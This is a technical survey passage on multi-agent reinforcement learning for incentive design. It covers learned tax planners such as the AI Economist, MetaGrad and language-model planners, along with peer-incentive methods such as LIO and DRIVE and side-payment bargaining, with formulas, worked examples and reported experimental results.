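Four or ten agents move around a grid picking up wood and stone. An agent can use one unit of each to build a house, which earns the agent 10 to 30 coins, depending on its building skill. Agents can also sell wood and stone to one another for up to 10 coins a unit. Moving or gathering takes 0.21 units of labour, trading takes 0.05 and building takes 2.1.

If $C$ is the number of coins an agent holds and $L$ is the labour it has done so far, its utility is

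$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - L, \qquad \eta = 0.23.$$

The exponent makes each extra coin worth a little less than the one before. One more coin adds about 0.59 to the utility of an agent with 10 coins, but only 0.35 to that of an agent with 100. An agent's reward at each step is the change in its utility.

Agents learn to specialise without being told to. An agent that would get 10 coins for a house can often do better by selling its wood and stone to one that would get 30, so the least skilled agents become gatherers and the most skilled become builders.

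An episode lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. The planner sets the tax rates at the start of each year. It can see market prices and what each agent owns and has earned, but not how skilled anyone is.

### One year's tax and rebate

The tax has seven brackets, starting at incomes of 0, 9, 39, 84, 160, 204 and 510 coins. For each bracket the planner picks a marginal rate between 0% and 100%, in steps of 5%, which applies only to the part of an agent's income inside that bracket. If $b_j$ is the lower edge of bracket $j$ and $\tau_j$ its rate, an agent with income $z$ owes

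$$T(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{7} \tau_j \, \max\bigl(0,\; \min(z, b_{j+1}) - b_j\bigr),$$

where the last bracket has no upper edge. At the end of the year the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares.

Suppose the rates on the first four brackets are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. An agent that earns 100 coins pays 0.9 on its first 9 coins, 6 on the next 30, 13.5 on the next 45 and 6.4 on the last 16, for a total of 26.8. If the other three agents earn 20, 30 and 50, the revenue is 45.2 coins and each agent gets a rebate of 11.3.

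| Income | Tax | Rebate | Income after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.1 | 11.3 | 28.2 |
| 30 | 5.1 | 11.3 | 36.2 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 11.3 | 51.1 |
| 100 | 26.8 | 11.3 | 84.5 |

Both income columns add up to 200, so the scheme satisfies budget balance. The rebate also offsets more of the tax in a small economy like this one. If the richest agent earns one more coin, it pays 0.40 in tax but gets a quarter of that back, so it keeps 0.70. With ten agents it would keep 0.64.

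### Two definitions of welfare

Transferring coins between agents doesn't change the total, so a planner whose only objective was to increase that total would have little reason to redistribute. Zheng and colleagues gave the planner one of two other objectives.

One is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and runs from 0 when one agent has everything to 1 when all have the same:

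$$\text{equality} = 1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}.$$

If the agents in the example start the year with nothing, the tax raises equality from 0.57 to 0.69 and the product from 113 to 139. Output could then fall by about 18% before the product dropped back to 113. The objective doesn't include labour, so how hard the agents had to work for their coins doesn't affect the score.

Zheng and colleagues call the other objective utilitarian. It sums agents' utilities with weights inversely proportional to income, so the utility of an agent earning 20 coins counts five times as much as that of an agent earning 100, whereas a utilitarian sum usually weights everyone equally. This objective does take labour into account.

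Both objectives differ from the plain sum of environment rewards that planners maximised in the prisoner's dilemma, and the experimenters chose which one to use. A percentage gain on one also can't be compared with the same percentage gain on the other.

### Training the planner and the agents together

The planner is an ordinary reinforcement learner, trained with PPO like the agents, and Yang and colleagues treat it as equivalent to the dual-RL planner that failed in Escape Room. Training is also difficult because the planner and agents learn at the same time. A change in taxes affects what the agents should do, and changes in their behaviour affect which taxes are best.

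Training is most likely to fail at the start, when agents work a lot and earn very little. If a heavy tax takes most of their income, they may learn to do nothing and never discover that building houses is profitable. Zheng and colleagues therefore train the agents without taxes first and phase in the disutility of labour. When they introduce taxes, they cap the planner's rates at 10% and gradually raise the cap.

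They also make the planner choose tax rates almost at random for a while. The agents can see the current rates, so this teaches them how to respond to many different schedules. Without this stage, the planner would judge each schedule by the behaviour of agents that hadn't yet learned to respond to it. The stage also makes taxes take effect sooner, because an agent that already knows how to respond to a 60% rate can adjust within the same episode.

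### The Saez tax as a baseline

The main baseline is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. For an income of $z$, it gives the marginal rate

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + a(z)\,e(z)}.$$

A higher rate at $z$ raises money from everyone who earns more than $z$ and discourages work among those who earn about $z$. The term $G(z)$ is the weight the planner puts on the welfare of those who earn more than $z$, and $a(z)$ grows with the income earned around $z$ relative to the number of people above it. The elasticity $e(z)$ is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra coin.

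The recommended rate is very sensitive to the elasticity. With $G = 0.2$ and $a = 2$, the formula gives a rate of 31% if the elasticity is 0.87 and 12% if it is 3. Both elasticities come from Gather-Trade-Build. Zheng and colleagues estimated a value of about 0.87 by the usual method of measuring how total income varies with the tax rate. When they instead tried many values in the formula and let agents learn under each resulting tax, a value of about 3 produced the highest welfare.

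They attribute much of this gap to trade. The formula assumes that people don't affect one another's earnings. But in the simulation, when the tax rate on incomes of 204 to 510 coins rises, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone, and prices fall. The two least skilled agents then earn less, although their incomes are far from that bracket.

To check their method, Zheng and colleagues first used an economy in which the formula's assumptions hold. A hundred agents each choose once how much to work, and nobody's choice affects anyone else. Over five runs, the learned planner's tax schedule was nearly the same as the formula's, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant.

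### Gains over other tax schedules

In Gather-Trade-Build with four agents, the learned planner beat the Saez tax formula by about 8% on the utilitarian objective and about 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were about 2% and 8.6%. Each result is an average over ten runs with different random seeds.

The Saez tax in these comparisons used the best elasticity from the search, which is generous to a baseline. Even so, a schedule adapted from US federal income tax, which Zheng and colleagues also tested, often beat it on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. They ran four more ten-agent economies in which a barrier of water kept some agents away from the wood. The learned planner scored highest in all four, but in one its lead over the US schedule on equality times productivity was not statistically significant.

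The remaining baseline was no tax, so every comparison was with another tax schedule or an untaxed economy. The same is true of the later tax studies. Agents in Gather-Trade-Build can buy wood from one another but can't pay one another to behave differently, so these experiments don't test peer incentives. Yang and colleagues also point out that nobody has shown Gather-Trade-Build to be a social dilemma. Its planner mainly balances output against equality, which is a different task from getting an agent to pull the lever in Escape Room.

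With four agents, the learned schedule's marginal rates were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and lowest on the brackets either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. US rates, by contrast, rise steadily with income. Under the learned schedule, the most skilled agent transferred 46% more to the others than under the baselines, and the least skilled earned 9% more from trading. Zheng and colleagues say that the economy is too complex for an intuitive explanation of the rates. Agents responded partly by shifting income between years to lower their tax, and the planner's gains already account for this.

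A later experiment suggests that the planner found a good fixed set of tax rates rather than learning to adjust them to the state of the economy. In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) retrained the planner with all its observations replaced by a constant, so that it could no longer see prices or incomes. Its performance didn't change across three runs. If it did only find fixed rates, the natural comparison would be a direct search over all seven of them. The search behind the Saez baseline covered only one number, the elasticity.

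Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the gains over the Saez tax "suggestive rather than decisive" because the ranking depends on the chosen definition of welfare and agents can only respond in ways the simulation includes. For example, an agent in Gather-Trade-Build can't emigrate or hide its income.

### MetaGrad in the same economy

Yang and colleagues ran MetaGrad on a smaller version of Gather-Trade-Build, with a 15-by-15-cell map and episodes of 100 steps, a tenth of the original length. The objective was equality times productivity, and they ran each method four times.

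When taxes were not phased in gradually, MetaGrad did better than both the US schedule and the same paper's implementation of the AI Economist. Its gain came from higher output, with less equality than under the US schedule. The less skilled agents still ended up with more coins, because skilled builders paid less tax and bought more from them.

In a second set of runs, the agents first learned in an untaxed economy, as in the original method. MetaGrad again beat the AI Economist, and it beat the US schedule in three runs out of four. In the fourth, welfare dropped abruptly after about 150,000 episodes. The AI Economist did not overtake the US schedule in the long run, contrary to what Zheng and colleagues had found. It taxed the three lowest brackets at more than 50%, and the least skilled agent stopped gathering.

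Yang and colleagues worked from the published description, used a much shorter game, and found the schedule for phasing in taxes hard to tune, so their result isn't a clean failure to replicate. Still, it makes the advantage over US rates look fragile, since a different setup was enough to remove it.

The most instructive result comes from a single MetaGrad run. Welfare reached an early peak at episode 1,300, after the planner raised equality very quickly by taxing skilled agents heavily, until agents of every skill level had nearly the same income. The skilled agents then had little reason to work, and output collapsed, reaching its lowest point around episode 8,900. The planner then changed its policy, and between episodes 25,000 and 100,000 output recovered while equality stayed roughly constant. The final tax schedule looked like the US one, with much lower rates on incomes between 39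 and 84 coins.

MetaGrad probably made this mistake because it looks only one step ahead in the agents' learning. Redistribution raises equality in the next episode, as in the worked example, where the product rose by more than a fifth before any agent had changed its behaviour. Output falls over many learning steps, and MetaGrad accounts for only the first. Welfare was also higher at episode 1,300 than at episode 100,000, so stopping the run at its best score would have selected a tax that was about to ruin the economy. Freezing the tax and training new agents under it, as Guresti and colleagues did with IQ-Flow, would have exposed the problem.

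### Larger economies

Several later studies use TaxAI, a simulated economy based on standard macroeconomic models. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) describes a government that learns how much to tax income, wealth and consumption, and how much to spend. Rawat reports that the original TaxAI study scaled up to ten thousand households, and that all seven learning methods in the study beat older optimisation techniques.

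Rawat also reports on a 2025 planner for the same economy that models the population as a distribution instead of tracking each household. With 1,000 households, it achieved four times the output per head of the Saez tax and nineteen times that of the US federal schedule. No plausible change in income tax would multiply a real country's output by nineteen, so the figure probably reflects how badly the simulated households do under the baseline more than how good the learned tax is.

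### Planners built on language models

Since 2024, some researchers have replaced the trained planner with a general-purpose language model that is not trained for the task. The model reads a description of the economy and a record of past tax rates and their results, then outputs the next set of rates.

Gasztowtt and colleagues tried this in three social dilemmas rather than in Gather-Trade-Build. They used seven-agent versions of Harvest and Cleanup, and a five-agent Escape Room with three levers, only one of which works in each episode. After each new set of incentives, the agents had several episodes to adapt before the planner was scored. The table shows the score each planner settled at and how many steps of scored play it took to reach it.

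| | Harvest | Cleanup | Escape Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4 after 36,000 | 35.6 after 90,000 | 25.3 after 32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.4 after 51,000 | 39.2 after 89,000 | 24.4 after 34 |
| AI Economist | 44.7 after 984,000 | 43.9 after 2,465,000 | 23.5 after 5,050 |
| Simple trial and error | 44.0 after 587,000 | 38.2 after 2,003,000 | 24.0 after 4,840 |
| MetaGrad | 16.5, not settled | 16.4, not settled | 2.5, not settled |

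The language models needed 19 to 160 times fewer steps than the AI Economist. Their final scores were similar in Harvest and Escape Room but lower in Cleanup, where the best policy gives a large reward for cleaning. The models tended to make small adjustments and avoid extreme values, and on some runs they never raised that reward far enough. When Gasztowtt and colleagues removed the description of the game and asked the models to maximise an unknown function, performance dropped in all three games. So part of their speed comes from prior knowledge of what sort of behaviour needs a reward.

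The fourth row is the least favorable to the AI Economist. The trial-and-error method, which tries combinations of incentives and mostly repeats whichever has scored best so far, did about as well as the AI Economist in two of the three games.

MetaGrad failed in this comparison, and Guresti and colleagues also had trouble reproducing its results. The comparison was somewhat unfair to MetaGrad, because differentiating through many learning steps takes so much computation that its agents got only one episode to adapt. In Cleanup, it started by rewarding every kind of action, including standing still, with about 1.5. The agents stopped moving before it could lower that reward, leaving it nothing to learn from. Gasztowtt and colleagues, however, got it to solve their Escape Room with a single fixed lever, a penalty for giving incentives and careful tuning.

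*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, for the 100 workers as well as the planner. Each worker had a skill level drawn from US census data and a short biography, such as a teacher who approves of taxes or an entrepreneur who resents them. Workers chose their weekly hours, and the planner adjusted tax rates once per tax year.

In Karten and colleagues' comparison of tax schedules, the Saez tax raised welfare more than the language model's schedule did, although their abstract describes the model's result as an improvement on the Saez tax. With seven brackets, the Saez schedule raised welfare by 114% over US federal rates, and the language model's schedule raised it by 93%. The Saez schedule also did better in a simpler version with three brackets. However, the Saez schedules had an advantage because the search for them began from the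 language model's solution.

Even the 93% is hard to interpret. In the seven-bracket version, workers lose utility when they are dissatisfied with their taxes, and Karten and colleagues set this penalty so that one badly chosen bracket halves a worker's utility. A tax schedule that happens to suit a worker's biography can therefore double the worker's utility without changing its income or hours.

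Their tests of tax-year length are more informative, and they are consistent with what happened to MetaGrad. The planner reached 62% of the best achievable welfare with 8 steps between tax changes and 90% with 128 steps. Longer years didn't help. Workers needed about 120 steps to settle after a change, so a planner on a shorter cycle was scoring its taxes before workers had finished adjusting. Welfare also depended on the model, with GPT-4o reaching 98% and Llama 90%. Both are now well behind the best models, so these results probably understate what a current one could do.

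Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner each year. In a society of three workers, two kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility than the other two.

In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) report a clearer advantage for a language model as planner. Their 50 simulated households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend, and the planner is told to build the society it considers best. Its taxes scored about as well as the Saez and US schedules on equality times productivity for the first 40 months, and better than both for the rest of the ten years. Using two other language models as the planner made little difference, though the score with GPT-4o fell slightly after month 100. Inflation settled at about 8%, higher than under the Saez tax.

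In one simulation, the untaxed economy came last throughout, with the lowest productivity and unemployment above 10%. In Gather-Trade-Build, the untaxed economy always had the highest productivity. The two simulations give opposite results on whether taxing and redistributing income makes people produce less, which is the main thing a planner has to know before it can set a tax.

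## How do agents learn to reward one another?

Agents can also reward each other without a planner. The simplest way to allow this is to add giving to their possible actions and have them learn when a gift is worthwhile through ordinary reinforcement learning. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that such an action could greatly improve learning in a game about a shared resource. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* reports that gifts also guide selfish learners to better outcomes in games with several equilibria, such as Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt, the gifts can stop once both agents cooperate, as a planner's incentives can. Giving is much harder to learn when the recipient needs an incentive every time it cooperates.

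### Why a "give reward" action works poorly

Suppose two agents are playing Escape Room and one can give the other a reward of 2 for pulling the lever. The giver has the same problem as a planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward changes the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes, and in the current episode the giver simply loses 2, so it tends to learn to stop giving.

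Yang and colleagues tested two learners with this extra action in their 2020 paper. One could give a fixed reward (set to 1.1, 1.5 or 2 in different tests), and the other could give any amount up to 2. Giving a reward reduced the giver's own. Each learner sometimes solved Escape Room, but results varied widely across 20 runs.

They also tried a simpler version in which only one agent could pull the lever and only the other could leave by the door and give rewards. The giver with the fixed reward never did better than its worst outcome. A different giver kept its policy fixed over many of the recipient's episodes, then learned from how well it did at the end. This slowly raised the pair's combined reward, but it required a recipient that learned quickly. The improvement is decent evidence that the delay causes the trouble.

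### Learning to Incentivize Others

Yang and colleagues proposed Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), which removes reward-giving from the agent's policy. Each agent has a second neural network, the incentive function, which takes the agent's own observation and the other agents' actions and outputs a reward for each of those agents. The rewards can't be negative, and the experimenters capped them at 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and at 2 in Escape Room and Cleanup.

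In LIO, every agent both gives rewards to other agents and receives rewards from them. Training follows the cycle that Yang and colleagues later used for MetaGrad, in which the agents play an episode, update their policies using their total rewards and play a new episode. Each LIO agent then adjusts its incentive function to increase its environment reward in the new episode, minus a penalty for giving rewards.

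The last step is possible because the giver can calculate how its incentives affected the recipient's update. If $\theta_j$ stands for the policy parameters of recipient $j$ and $\eta$ for its learning rate, the update is

$$\hat\theta_j = \theta_j + \eta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_j} \log \pi_j(a_t \mid o_t)\; G_t,$$

where $o_t$ is what the recipient observes at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it takes and $G_t$ is its return from that step on, incentives included. If the giver had paid a little more for pulling the lever, $G_t$ would have been larger after that action, and the update would have made pulling the lever more likely. The giver can work out how much more likely without waiting to see.

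Let $\phi_i$ be the parameters of agent $i$'s incentive function, $J_i$ its expected environment return in the new episode, $L_i$ the total it gave away in the first episode and $\alpha$ the weight on that cost. The giver then follows the gradient

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \left(\nabla_{\phi_i} \hat\theta_j\right)^\top \nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J_i(\hat\theta) \;-\; \alpha \nabla_{\phi_i} L_i.$$

The formula is almost the same as MetaGrad's. The important difference is that it uses one agent's environment return, $J_i$, where MetaGrad uses social welfare. In the ten-player prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a planner would multiply the change in behaviour by the whole group's gain, while a LIO agent would multiply it only by its own gain of a third of a point.

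The cost affects only the incentive function, because the policy doesn't control what the agent gives. $J_i$ also excludes incentives received from other agents, since the policy already learns from them.

The giver also benefits from waiting for the new episode. When Yang and colleagues used the first episode for both updates, with a statistical correction, the giver earned much less and gave more than it needed to.

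### The proof of mutual cooperation

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents learn to cooperate in one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1, as in the earlier version, but raises the other agent's by 2 instead of 3.

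For the proof, an agent's policy is a single number $p$, its probability of cooperating. Suppose its partner gives it $c$ for cooperating and $d$ for defecting. Whatever the partner does, cooperating then changes the agent's reward by $c - d - 1$, so its update is

$$\Delta p = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\,(c - d - 1).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one round later. Dividing the reward per round by $1-\gamma$ gives the discounted total for an endless game.

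Now take the giver's side. Each unit of $p$ is worth 2 per round to the giver, or $2/(1-\gamma)$ in total, and each unit of $c$ adds $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ to the recipient's next $p$. Multiplying the two gives the slope of the giver's return. With a learning rate of $\beta$ for the incentives, the updates are

$$\Delta c = \frac{2\beta\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \Delta d = -\frac{2\beta\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

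Neither update depends on what the agents are currently doing, so the difference $c - d$ grows by the same amount at every step. Once it exceeds 1, every policy update makes cooperation more likely. The same holds with the roles reversed, so both agents end up cooperating. With both learning rates at 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99, the difference grows by 0.04 per step. Starting from zero, it reaches 1 after 25 steps, and until then both agents are learning to defect.

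This recovery would be harder for most learners than the proof suggests. The proof adjusts $p$ directly, so an agent that almost always defects responds to incentives as strongly as any other. A typical policy network responds very weakly when it almost always defects, as the agents did in Baumann and colleagues' experiments. Yang and colleagues made their agents sometimes act at random so that they would keep discovering the effects of incentives.

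### What happens when the giver has to pay

A larger limitation is that $\alpha$ is zero in both the proof and the matching experiment, so a giver loses nothing by giving. The difference between the incentives therefore keeps growing after cooperation is secure. A giver would hand out 3 as readily as 1.1, although its partner's cooperation is worth only 2 to the giver.

Sun, Pieroth and colleagues (2022), in *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives*, redid the analysis with real transfers, so that every reward an agent gives comes out of its own. With the same payoffs, the update for the cooperation bonus becomes

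$$\Delta c = \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma} - p\right),$$

where $p$ is now the partner's probability of cooperating after its latest update. The first term in the bracket is the giver's gain from the change in its partner's behaviour. The second is the cost of a larger bonus, which the giver pays every time its partner cooperates.

When the partner always cooperates, $p$ is 1, and the giver cuts the bonus unless $2\eta/(1-\gamma)$ is at least 1. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the learning rate $\eta$ must be at least 0.005 to meet this condition. Sun and colleagues prove that two agents with identical starting points reach lasting mutual cooperation if the condition holds. If the condition fails, their probability of cooperating does not converge to 1.

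At the learning rate of 0.001 that Yang and colleagues used, the giver would start cutting the bonus once its partner cooperated more than 20% of the time. This doesn't mean their experiment would have failed, because a learning rate for a single probability isn't directly comparable to one for a neural network. But the proof of cooperation needs an extra condition once payment is introduced.

The cause is the same short horizon that led MetaGrad to overtax skilled workers. The giver counts the full bonus as a loss, but counts its benefit only through its effect on one learning step. It therefore has little incentive to keep rewarding cooperation it already has, even if that cooperation would disappear without the bonus.

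### The prisoner's dilemma and Escape Room

In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, agents could see what both had done in the previous round. Over 20 runs, two LIO agents converged to a joint reward near −2, the best possible, compared with −4 for mutual defection. A LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner ended up defecting while its partner cooperated.

Escape Room is a better test because agents gave up some of their own reward when they rewarded others. Groups of LIO agents came close to the maximum total reward, which was 9 with two agents and 8 with three, again over 20 runs. They also reached the maximum of 17 in a game with five agents, three of whom had to pull the lever.

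All the agents started with the same design and developed different roles during training. The agents that ended up at the lever received incentives for pulling it and almost nothing for other actions. The agent that ended up at the door received almost nothing from the others, because they had nothing to gain by rewarding it. In one two-agent run, the giver didn't provide an incentive in every episode. Yang and colleagues suggest that it could withhold the incentive when its partner was already inclined to pull the lever.

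Training is reportedly sensitive to $\alpha$, the weight on the cost of giving rewards. Early on, this cost pushes rewards towards zero immediately, while the benefit appears only after the recipient has learned from them. If $\alpha$ is too large, the agents stop giving before they can discover that it helps. If it is zero, they may give large rewards that serve no purpose. Values of 0.001 and 0.0001 generally worked well.

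Escape Room seems to be an exception, with $\alpha$ set to 1, but the experimenters used a separate optimiser for the cost, with a learning rate one tenth of the one for the benefit. The step size of this type of optimiser depends mainly on the learning rate, so the cost probably had much less influence than a weight of 1 suggests.

In the standard version of LIO, each agent also reads the other agents' policy parameters. In a decentralised version, each agent instead estimates the others' policies from their actions and then simulates their updates. This version solved Escape Room with two and three agents, but learned more slowly than the standard one. Each agent still had to know what the others observed, what rewards they received and that they were learning by policy gradient.

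### Division of labour in Cleanup

In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues trained pairs of agents on two small maps, with five runs per method. LIO agents collected far more apples than ordinary learners, learners with a give-reward action, or agents with a built-in aversion to earning more than others. They scored nearly as high as a system trained centrally to maximise the joint reward. One LIO agent cleaned the river while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

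To find out what the apple picker was rewarding, the experimenters paired it with scripted agents at several points in training. At 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, it gave significantly more reward to an agent that removed waste than to one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses. By then its training partner rarely missed, so the apple picker may have lost the ability to tell the two apart through lack of practice.

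Some of this success depended on help from the experimenters. The incentive function received a signal showing which agents had fired the cleaning beam, much like the one MetaGrad received. The penalty for giving was also tiny. With $\alpha$ at 0.0001, giving the maximum incentive of 2 incurred a penalty of 0.0002, while an apple was worth 1. The experiment shows that a selfish agent can learn which behaviour to reward, but gives little evidence about whether it would do so under a realistic penalty.

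Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) also ran LIO in Cleanup, in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*. With two agents, they saw the same division of labour, and the agent that started near the river became the cleaner. With three agents, they report that "no clear strategy evolves". Two agents need only one giver and one cleaner, but when there are three, two of them may each benefit if the other rewards the cleaner.

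An alternative is to let agents trade shares in each other's rewards, so that no extra reward has to come from outside the game. If each agent in the prisoner's dilemma holds half of the other's reward, both get −1 when they cooperate, −1.5 when one defects and −2 when both do. Cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does. But when agents could decide in each round whether to pool their rewards, and pooling required both to agree, they learned to defect and keep their rewards separate. They did learn to cooperate when each trade stayed in force until both agreed to reverse it, though this took a long time. In three-agent Cleanup, one agent learned to clean under share trading.

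### DRIVE

LIO agents have to learn how much reward to give one another. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), which instead calculates the amount from the agents' own rewards. The designer fixes a rule for exchanging reward, and the agents follow it while learning how to act.

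After each step, an agent checks whether it did at least as well as it had expected. If so, it sends its reward $u_i$ to its neighbours, who are the agents it can exchange messages with. Each neighbour $j$ replies with $\bar u_j - u_i$, where $\bar u_j$ is the neighbour's average reward so far in the current round of training. The reply is negative if the sender is doing better than the neighbour usually does. The agent's reward for learning becomes

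$$u_i' = u_i + \min_j\left(\bar u_j - u_i\right) - \min_k\left(\bar u_i - u_k\right).$$

The first minimum covers the replies that agent $i$ receives, and the second covers the replies it sends to neighbours $k$ that contacted it. Either term is zero if there was no such exchange.

Take the prisoner's dilemma from the LIO proof, and suppose one agent keeps defecting while the other keeps cooperating. The defector sends its reward of 0. The cooperator, whose average is −3, replies with −3. The defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0, so the two have swapped rewards. An agent's reward after the exchange is then:

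| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 | 0 |
| **Defect** | −3 | −2 |

Cooperating is better by 2 in both columns. In any prisoner's dilemma, the swap makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does.

This argument assumes that the exploited agent's average has already fallen to −3. If its partner defects once after a long period of mutual cooperation, the agent's average is still close to −1, so it replies with about −1. The defector also ends up with about −1, which is what it would have got by cooperating, but the penalty grows if it keeps defecting. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that one lucky or unlucky step wouldn't trigger a large transfer. They don't claim to prove that learning converges.

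With two agents in a steady state, the exchange satisfies budget balance because one gains what the other loses, but with more agents it may not. If a defector exploits two neighbours, the rule gives 3 to each neighbour but takes only 3 from the defector, because the defector's reward depends only on the lowest reply. The extra 3 comes from outside the game. Altmann and colleagues prefer the minimum to a sum or an average because it gives the most exploited neighbour the most influence.

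### When the rewards change

DRIVE is mainly designed to keep working when the size of the rewards changes. If every reward in a prisoner's dilemma doubles, the agents still face the same dilemma, but the smallest incentive that works doubles too. In LIO's version, $c - d$ then has to exceed 2 instead of 1. Because of the cap of 3, LIO can't work there once the rewards triple.

MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange), an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, has even less margin for an increase in the game's rewards. Its tokens must be worth at least 1 in this game, and the standard setting is exactly 1, so any increase makes the tokens too small.

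Learners can rescale their returns to a standard size before each update, which makes ordinary policy gradient unaffected by such changes. This doesn't fix the incentives, because rescaling leaves the ratio between incentives and environment rewards unchanged, as Altmann and colleagues point out in a shorter version of the paper. DRIVE avoids the problem by using differences between rewards, which grow and shrink with the rewards.

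They tested it on three kinds of game. The table gives the reward per time step in the two-agent versions. These rewards were calculated for the Coin Game and measured for Harvest, where defectors also disable other agents.

| | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone defector | Lone cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Coin Game | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Harvest | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.9 | −0.01 |

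All three have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, so swapping the last two columns would make cooperation the better choice in each. The experiments also included a four-agent Coin Game and used twelve agents in Harvest. Each method ran 20 times for 4,000 epochs of ten episodes each.

With unchanged rewards, DRIVE had no clear advantage over MATE. Both had the highest share of correctly coloured coins in the two-agent Coin Game, ahead of LIO. DRIVE did slightly better than MATE with four agents but slightly worse in Harvest.

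Altmann and colleagues then multiplied all rewards by a factor that changed during training. In one set of runs the factor rose steadily from 1 to 5, and in another it started at 10 and rose by 1 every 1,000 epochs. In others it decayed from 1 to about 0.02, or swung between zero and a shrinking maximum. In the prisoner's dilemma, LIO's cap of 3 becomes too low halfway through the steady rise, and is far too low from the beginning when the factor starts at 10.

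DRIVE's learning curves hardly changed, except for temporary dips when the swinging factor came close to zero. All outcomes are then worth nearly the same, so there is little to learn from. LIO kept its level of cooperation in the four-agent Coin Game but lost much of it in the other games. MATE coped only with the steady rise in Harvest, and in some other cases it did worse than learners without incentives.

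The test suits DRIVE very well because everyone's rewards changed by the same factor at the same time, and differences between rewards can absorb that kind of change. It would be harder if only some agents' rewards changed, and the proofs don't cover that case. The comparison also kept MATE's tokens at their original value. In *MEDIATE* (2025), agents agree among themselves on the value of their tokens. Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai adapt the tokens during training and report faster learning than MATE with four agents (*Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, 2026).

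DRIVE also relies on defectors to start the exchange that penalises them. In the two-agent game, a defector that never sends its reward keeps the full 0, and its partner stays at −3. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent gains no stable advantage, because it gives up the chance of a reply that would raise its reward. But a reply would raise its reward only if all the neighbours that replied were averaging more than it had just earned, which is rare for a successful defector. In larger groups, a defector can still avoid the penalty by not sending its reward, however many of its neighbours are truthful, although a single truthful neighbour is enough to penalise it if it does send.

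## Does free bargaining over payments lead to the best outcome?

LIO agents learn what to give and DRIVE agents follow a fixed rule of exchange, but neither can make deals. Economists have studied players who can do so through side payments, which are binding promises by one player to pay another if certain actions are taken. In the original prisoner's dilemma, any side payment between 1 and 3 for cooperating leaves both agents better off, so by Coase's reasoning they should agree on one if bargaining costs nothing.

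The argument works well when only one side acts. Jackson and Wilkie (2002), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, confirm that a laundry can pay a polluting steel mill to produce the amount that maximises their total payoff. In a social dilemma, both sides act and can make offers, and an agent may use its offers to gain an advantage rather than to maximise the total payoff.

### Offers first, play second

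Jackson and Wilkie study a two-stage game. All players first announce side payments at the same time, then see the offers and choose their actions. Everyone knows all the payoffs, bargaining costs nothing and every promise is kept. An offer can depend on anybody's actions, including those of the player who makes it.

In the main example, players A and B each decide whether to contribute to a public good. Contributing costs 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3, so a lone contributor ends up with −1 while the other player gets 4. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. The table lists A's payoff and then B's under three sets of offers.

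| | No offers | Each offers 2 | A changes its offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both contribute** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| **Only A contributes** | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Only B contributes** | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| **Neither contributes** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without offers, neither player contributes. If both contributed and one then stopped, that player would gain 2 and the other would lose 3, so each has reason to offer the other between 2 and 3 for contributing. An offer of 2 is enough. When both players make this offer, a player never does worse by contributing, so joint contribution becomes an equilibrium.

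However, A can do better by changing its offer. Suppose B still offers 2, but A now promises B 1.1 for every contribution, including A's own. The payment for A's own contribution cancels most of B's offer, leaving A with a net payment of only 0.9 for contributing. Contributing costs A at least 1, so A has committed itself to not contributing. B can see this, and contributes anyway because contributing alone costs it 1 and A pays it 1.1. A ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, while the total falls from 4 to 3.

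B could do the same to A, so the offers of 2 are not stable. No other pair of definite offers is stable in this example, so in every equilibrium the players randomise over their offers, and the result is inefficient.

### What two players can agree on

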